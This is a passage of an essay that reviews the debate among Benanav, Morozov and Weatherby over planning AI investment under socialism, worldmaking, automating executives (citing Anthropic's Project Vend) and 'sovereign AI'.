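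His main device is to split money into two currencies. People would receive credits, which they could spend on consumption but not trade or invest. Firms would pay their costs in points. A firm that sold a lot would have points left over, but nobody could turn them into personal income or keep them to finance expansion. Market success would therefore no longer make anyone rich or let them decide what gets built next.

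A firm that wanted to expand would apply to its sector's Investment Board, made up of technical experts and representatives of workers, consumers and the wider public. The board would ask what the project would improve and what it would cost, and would expect no financial return. An open statistical system, the Data Matrix, would forecast the effects of different choices, such as cutting emissions faster while shortening the working week. Separately, a publicly funded Free Sector would support artists, political movements and associations, which could try out ideas without justifying them first.

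Benanav's plan takes up the socialist calculation debate of the 1920s and 1930s. Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek held that no planner could use resources sensibly without market prices. Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher whom Benanav admires, wanted to compare plans in physical quantities, such as tonnes and hours, instead of prices. Benanav keeps markets for everyday trade between firms. In *Constructing a Socialist Investment Function*, Benanav (2025) likens his plan to one by the economist Pat Devine, but says his relies less on negotiation because he wants procedures that still work when people permanently disagree.

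### Values that form in use

Morozov began the exchange with *Socialism After AI*, in The Ideas Letter. He thought Benanav's plan unusually detailed, but saw in it a common fault of socialists who design whole economies, which is to treat technology as neutral equipment that a better government could use for better goals. He cites the historian David Noble, who showed that managers automating factories could choose among methods and preferred those that moved knowledge from the shop floor to the office, even when this was less efficient. In Noble's best-known case, one kind of machine tool recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them, while another followed a program that engineers had written elsewhere. Manufacturers backed the second. A workers' government that inherited those machines would also inherit the division of knowledge between machinists and engineers that managers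 had chosen.

In Morozov's view, language models reflect similar decisions. Companies chose to train them on cheaply collected text, tune them to sound fluent, charge for them by use, and put them in a chat window, which makes a model feel more like somebody to talk to than a library.

Morozov's main objection is that people form some of the values a board would apply through using AI, so they can't settle those values first and then hand them to the board as instructions. Students, for example, are working out what counts as cheating while using chatbots, and Morozov notes that "Nobody voted to make chatting to bots part of everyday life."

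Morozov imagines an Investment Board that orders AI systems to be fair according to agreed measures, protect privacy, save energy and promote well-being. The result might meet every target and still feel designed "over our heads". He compares it to clumsy attempts to make image generators produce diverse pictures. In the best-known case, which he doesn't name, Google's Gemini drew Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms in February 2024, and Google stopped it from drawing people for months. He thinks people laughed because the company had treated diversity as a setting, not because they objected to diversity as an aim.

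Morozov calls the alternative worldmaking, activity that creates new abilities, practices and values instead of serving the ones people already have. It extends ecological reason, which he had illustrated with one man and a stone, to whole societies. He thinks Silicon Valley's entrepreneurs are good at worldmaking, though they do it for profit, and that socialists have mostly left it to them. He would like cities, cooperatives and political movements to run many AI projects of their own. A city might maintain models trained on public documents and use them in schools, clinics and housing offices under rules set by its residents. Archivists might build models for endangered languages, much as Te Hiku Media did with Māori speech. Institutions would fund such experiments on a large scale and let people change or abandon them. He would judge a system by whether it opened "new spaces of competence,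 understanding, and cooperation", and for whom.

### Somebody has to choose

Benanav replied in *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (The Ideas Letter) that Morozov had skipped the central problem of economics. A cooperative can play with an existing chatbot for very little money, but a city that builds AI into its clinics needs data systems, specialist staff, computing power and energy, and it takes them from other projects. Supporting many experiments doesn't remove this competition for resources, because somebody still decides which ones grow.

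In his example of how the plan would work, a school's teachers could try existing AI tools without asking any board, using their ordinary budget and their own time. Suppose the school then proposed a new AI application for its whole district, with the hardware and technical staff to run it, at a cost of 20 to 30 million points. If the education sector had 100 million points to invest that year, the project would take 20 to 30 percent of them. Five such projects at the lower cost, or three at the higher, would leave little or nothing for new school buildings. Morozov does not say in his essay how the board should decide which districts to refuse, or even whether there should be a board.

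Benanav adds that some changes work only if many projects fit together. Electric buses need charging points, a stronger grid and towns with sensible bus routes, and separate experiments won't supply all of these. His plan therefore includes committees with renewable five-year mandates to coordinate investment across industries.

He also denies that AI is special in changing the values of its users. Having a child, emigrating or taking up a vocation changes people's values too, and nobody concludes that people can't make such choices responsibly. (The philosopher L. A. Paul made parenthood the standard example of this puzzle in 2014.) Benanav says his boards would choose between rival projects, each embodying some view of what matters, and that people would revise their values as they saw the results. He objects that Morozov portrays him as fixing values in advance.

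Both men have a case. Morozov had written that Benanav's values evolve and that Benanav's socialism was "inherently experimental". But he had also written that participatory boards of every kind presuppose that "we already know what we value". Benanav's reply addressed that second remark and answered it well.

Some of what Benanav wrote about AI is out of date. He said that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out complex tasks by themselves, "remain undelivered" even though companies kept announcing them, but by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. He also said that AI's costs, unlike those of solar power and batteries, were not falling rapidly, although its prices had been falling since 2023. Neither mistake weakens his argument about scarcity, because working agents attract more users and so increase the demand for computing power.

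### The vending machine and the chief executive

Weatherby's *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, criticises Morozov and Benanav for treating the ideas behind AI as separate from the machines. He traces AI to the mathematics of optimisation, which finds the choice that scores best on some measure. In the 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig devised a method for finding the best plan within a set of limits, and economists in the same period began describing people as maximisers too. Weatherby concludes that AI embodies the kind of decision-making that managers claim as their own skill. Clerks and chief executives both turn information into decisions, so he sees no natural point at which automation would stop as it moves up a company.

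His evidence is Project Vend, in which Anthropic put a version of Claude in charge of a real vending machine. Claude ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation "for marketing purposes" and failed to make a profit. Anthropic then added a second model as chief executive, which lectured the first about discipline and later discussed "eternal transcendence" with it at night. Results improved, but Anthropic thought this might have happened despite the second model. Weatherby takes Anthropic's ambition more seriously than the results, which is reasonable because the company has replaced those models several times. He stresses that he is "not making a policy proposal" and doubts that companies will abolish their chief executives, but he thinks the possibility explains why some billionaires behave as if they were under siege.

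This argument leaves open who would make the decisions about AI that automated executives carry out. Weatherby himself quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off". Somebody has to decide how much profit to give up for a shorter working week before an algorithm can run a firm. If the shareholders decide, the firm will pursue the same ends as before and save on executives' salaries. If the workers decide, they will need some way of settling their disagreements, which would be something like Benanav's boards.

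Morozov replied to Weatherby that management is the least important part of a modern chief executive's job. He wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic persuade investors to believe in a future, and that he would accept that AI could replace them when a system persuaded Saudi Arabia's rulers to write a billion-dollar cheque. This is a fair description of chief executives whose companies must raise money on that scale, but we can learn little from it about those whose companies don't, such as the head of a paint manufacturer.

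### Mars or the light switch

Morozov devoted most of his reply, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, to Benanav. He pointed out that Benanav's rebuttal never mentions the Free Sector, although the original essays describe its associations as "value creators". In Morozov's reading, values pass from the Free Sector to the boards, then to firms, and finally to the people who live with the results, and the longer that chain is, the less those people feel that the values are theirs. He said this was his complaint about the imaginary board's fair and balanced AI, and that Benanav had instead spent five paragraphs refuting the claim that boards would stifle innovation.

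Morozov also doubts that a firm can balance efficiency against care as the plan supposes. Benanav's firms have real budgets and can go into receivership, so they must justify every aim in their accounts. Morozov predicts that they will "efficiently pursue care" and so remain bound by efficiency. A hospital that had to prove its kindness to a board would probably count minutes at the bedside, and a nurse who spent an hour with one frightened patient could make the hospital's figures look worse. This is his old argument against solutionism, and it is the best part of the reply. But he admits that "we genuinely do not know" what it would mean to pursue care caringly, and a board would have to fund hospitals before anyone found out.

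His larger objection is that nobody would fight for such a system. If people must choose between colonising Mars and debating which lights to turn off at home, he suspects most will choose Mars. He thinks capitalism's defenders understood this long ago. In 1991 the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything", because it is a set of rules under which people try things and find out what they want. On that view, proof that planners could allocate resources as well as markets do would not refute the case for markets. Morozov had made a similar point in an earlier New Left Review essay, *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, where he described Silicon Valley as capitalism's most promising source of new myths about itself.

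His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software from instructions in ordinary language. Someone who builds a prototype with it faces real limits, including the number of tokens she can afford, yet she experiences the work as making something new. Morozov, who had felt this himself when he made his language app, thinks the feeling keeps capitalism attractive even though its promise is often fraudulent. He also treats a working agent as a familiar tool, while Benanav, in the same issue, wrote that agents had not been delivered. Morozov goes too far when he adds that we don't yet know any AI except the capitalist kind, since Apertus and Te Hiku's transcription program are exceptions.

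Morozov largely conceded that he had no institutions to offer: "The man wants blueprints; I've handed him a mood board." He explained that he had once thought the calculation debate worth winning and had since solved many of its puzzles, but that the solutions mattered less than he had hoped. He accused Benanav in turn of saying nothing about how his economy might come about. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026), a report for the research group Autonomy published on 21 May 2026, answered that criticism by describing a transition through a series of reforms, each shifting enough power to make the next one possible. Morozov's doubt about whether people would want the result still stands.

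### A flag on somebody else's chips

Governments have a simpler answer, that each country should direct its own AI. "Sovereign AI" usually means that a country controls the computers, data and models it relies on. Morozov (2025) said in a post that his November 2025 essay for *Le Monde diplomatique*, "Sovereignty for sale", was about the emptiness of the rhetoric behind the term.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* traces much of the popularity of the term "AI sovereignty" to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own AI. Nvidia sells the equipment for doing so, and a government that follows his advice may end up owning a data centre but depending on one American company for the equipment inside it.

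Morozov had promoted a more demanding idea of technological sovereignty, as a set of democratic measures to restrain digital companies. openDemocracy's *Digital sovereignty a la russe* credits his influence for this understanding of the term in western Europe. By this definition, it matters whether citizens can make a company change what it does, whatever its nationality.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, find little of that ambition in Brussels. The European Union subsidises huge computing centres, steers savings towards start-ups and loosens rules. When European firms do succeed, much of the value goes to the American companies whose models and computers they use. Europe's response is technological defeatism because, they say, it treats AI as "a tsunami to brace for, or a wave to ride", and never as something anyone could redirect.

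Brookings (2026) grants that governments have valid reasons to want control over important systems, but argues that no country can separate itself entirely because AI rests on research, supply chains and data that cross borders. Singapore's SEA-LION, for example, adapts foreign models. A country can depend on others for its tools and still choose what to use them for, as long as it has more than one supplier.

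Morozov linked sovereignty and worldmaking in a public lecture at the London School of Economics on 5 October 2026. According to the advance announcement, LSE's *Socialism after AI* (2026), he would argue that the left lacks a theory of how people act through technology. He would also connect Europe's search for sovereign AI to the much longer experience of technological dependence in poorer countries. The announcement describes the stakes as control of the systems through which societies "learn, create, remember, govern and make worlds". It promises a theory but does not mention institutions. Morozov had republished the original essay in Spanish that August, as *El socialismo después de la IA*, so Benanav's rebuttal had evidently not changed his mind.

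### Does determinism come back?

Morozov's claim that AI reshapes the people who must judge it sounds like a form of the determinism he has spent his career attacking.

Most of Morozov's argument is not determinist. He says only that using AI changes what people value, and he leaves open how, whereas a determinist would say that chatbots make people lonely, or wise, wherever they are introduced. He insists that companies' decisions about training, pricing and the chat window gave AI its present form, and that different decisions would produce different habits. Soft determinists and most of their critics could accept this, as could Benanav, whose example of parenthood makes the same point.

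Morozov goes further when he writes that "there is no stable vantage point from which to govern" and that better procedures can't fix this. To support this, he would need to show that AI changes nearly everyone, in much the same direction, before anyone can object. But some people never use a technology, and others use it and come to dislike it. Parents and legislators who had carried smartphones for more than a decade still banned them from classrooms. Most of the Tennessee pupils who had an AI tutor hardly spoke to it, so it is unlikely to have changed their idea of learning. In these passages he also writes about "AI" much as his opponents wrote about "the Internet", as one thing with one effect, although a crime map and a chatbot have little in common as influences on character.

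The circularity he describes also affects his own proposal. If users' values shift as they use a system, the residents who run a city's AI experiment are no better placed to judge it than a board is. Suppose that 40 of 100 teachers favour an AI tutor before a trial and 70 favour it afterwards. The additional 30 may have learned that it teaches well, or they may have stopped minding that pupils no longer struggle through a hard book alone. The vote would be the same in both cases. The teachers could write down beforehand what they would count as failure, then judge the trial by that list as well as by their later opinions. If the two assessments differed, they would at least know that something had changed and could argue about whether it was for the better. This procedure helps, and Morozov needs something like it too, because he already proposes to judge AI by the competence and cooperation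 it makes possible, a standard he chose in advance.

### Does the critic owe a plan?

Carr and Winograd had both complained before this dispute that Morozov lacks a programme. He has sometimes made concrete suggestions. il manifesto reported years ago that he had called, provocatively, for the expropriation of big data. But neither that proposal nor his later "Manhattan Project" for culture and education includes a way for a society to decide between one use of AI and another.

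A critic doesn't always owe an alternative. Readers can accept Morozov's account of what was wrong with a smart bin without asking what he would replace it with. He could also say that the demand for a blueprint is itself solutionist, since it asks for a design before people have agreed on the problem. Benanav's plan is open to some suspicion on this ground, because a Data Matrix would need many engineers, and Cybersyn's engineers were also supposed to consult workers but often didn't.

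That defence fails when the critic asks for resources. Morozov wants institutions to support experiments "at scale, with real resources", and those resources belong to people who may prefer a hospital wing. He replies that scarcity and trade-offs are historical products, and that a new world can make an old choice irrelevant. This is partly true, because a small speech model for one language needs far less computing than a general chatbot, so a different idea of what AI is for can reduce the resources needed. But however people define scarcity, a processor training the archivists' model overnight can't train the clinic's at the same time.

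In 2013 Morozov left it to democratic politics to set limits on technology. He has since moved away from that answer, writing in 2026, "Meaning does not arrive by vote". That may be so, but democracies do decide budgets by vote. He can answer Benanav without designing a complete economy, but he needs to say who would pick the experiments and who could stop one.

One answer could be a small lottery, which Benanav's own plan has room for. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some grants for unusual research this way since 2013, choosing at random among applications that meet a basic standard. An education board with 100 million points could put 10 million into a lottery and fund a hundred school experiments at 100,000 points each, without requiring anyone to justify them in detail. The board would have to choose only when a school asked for a large sum, such as 20 million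 points, to expand its experiment. This would give Morozov his many experiments and Benanav a public decision about the expensive ones. They would still have to settle what happens when a school wants to keep an experiment that everyone else no longer wants to fund.
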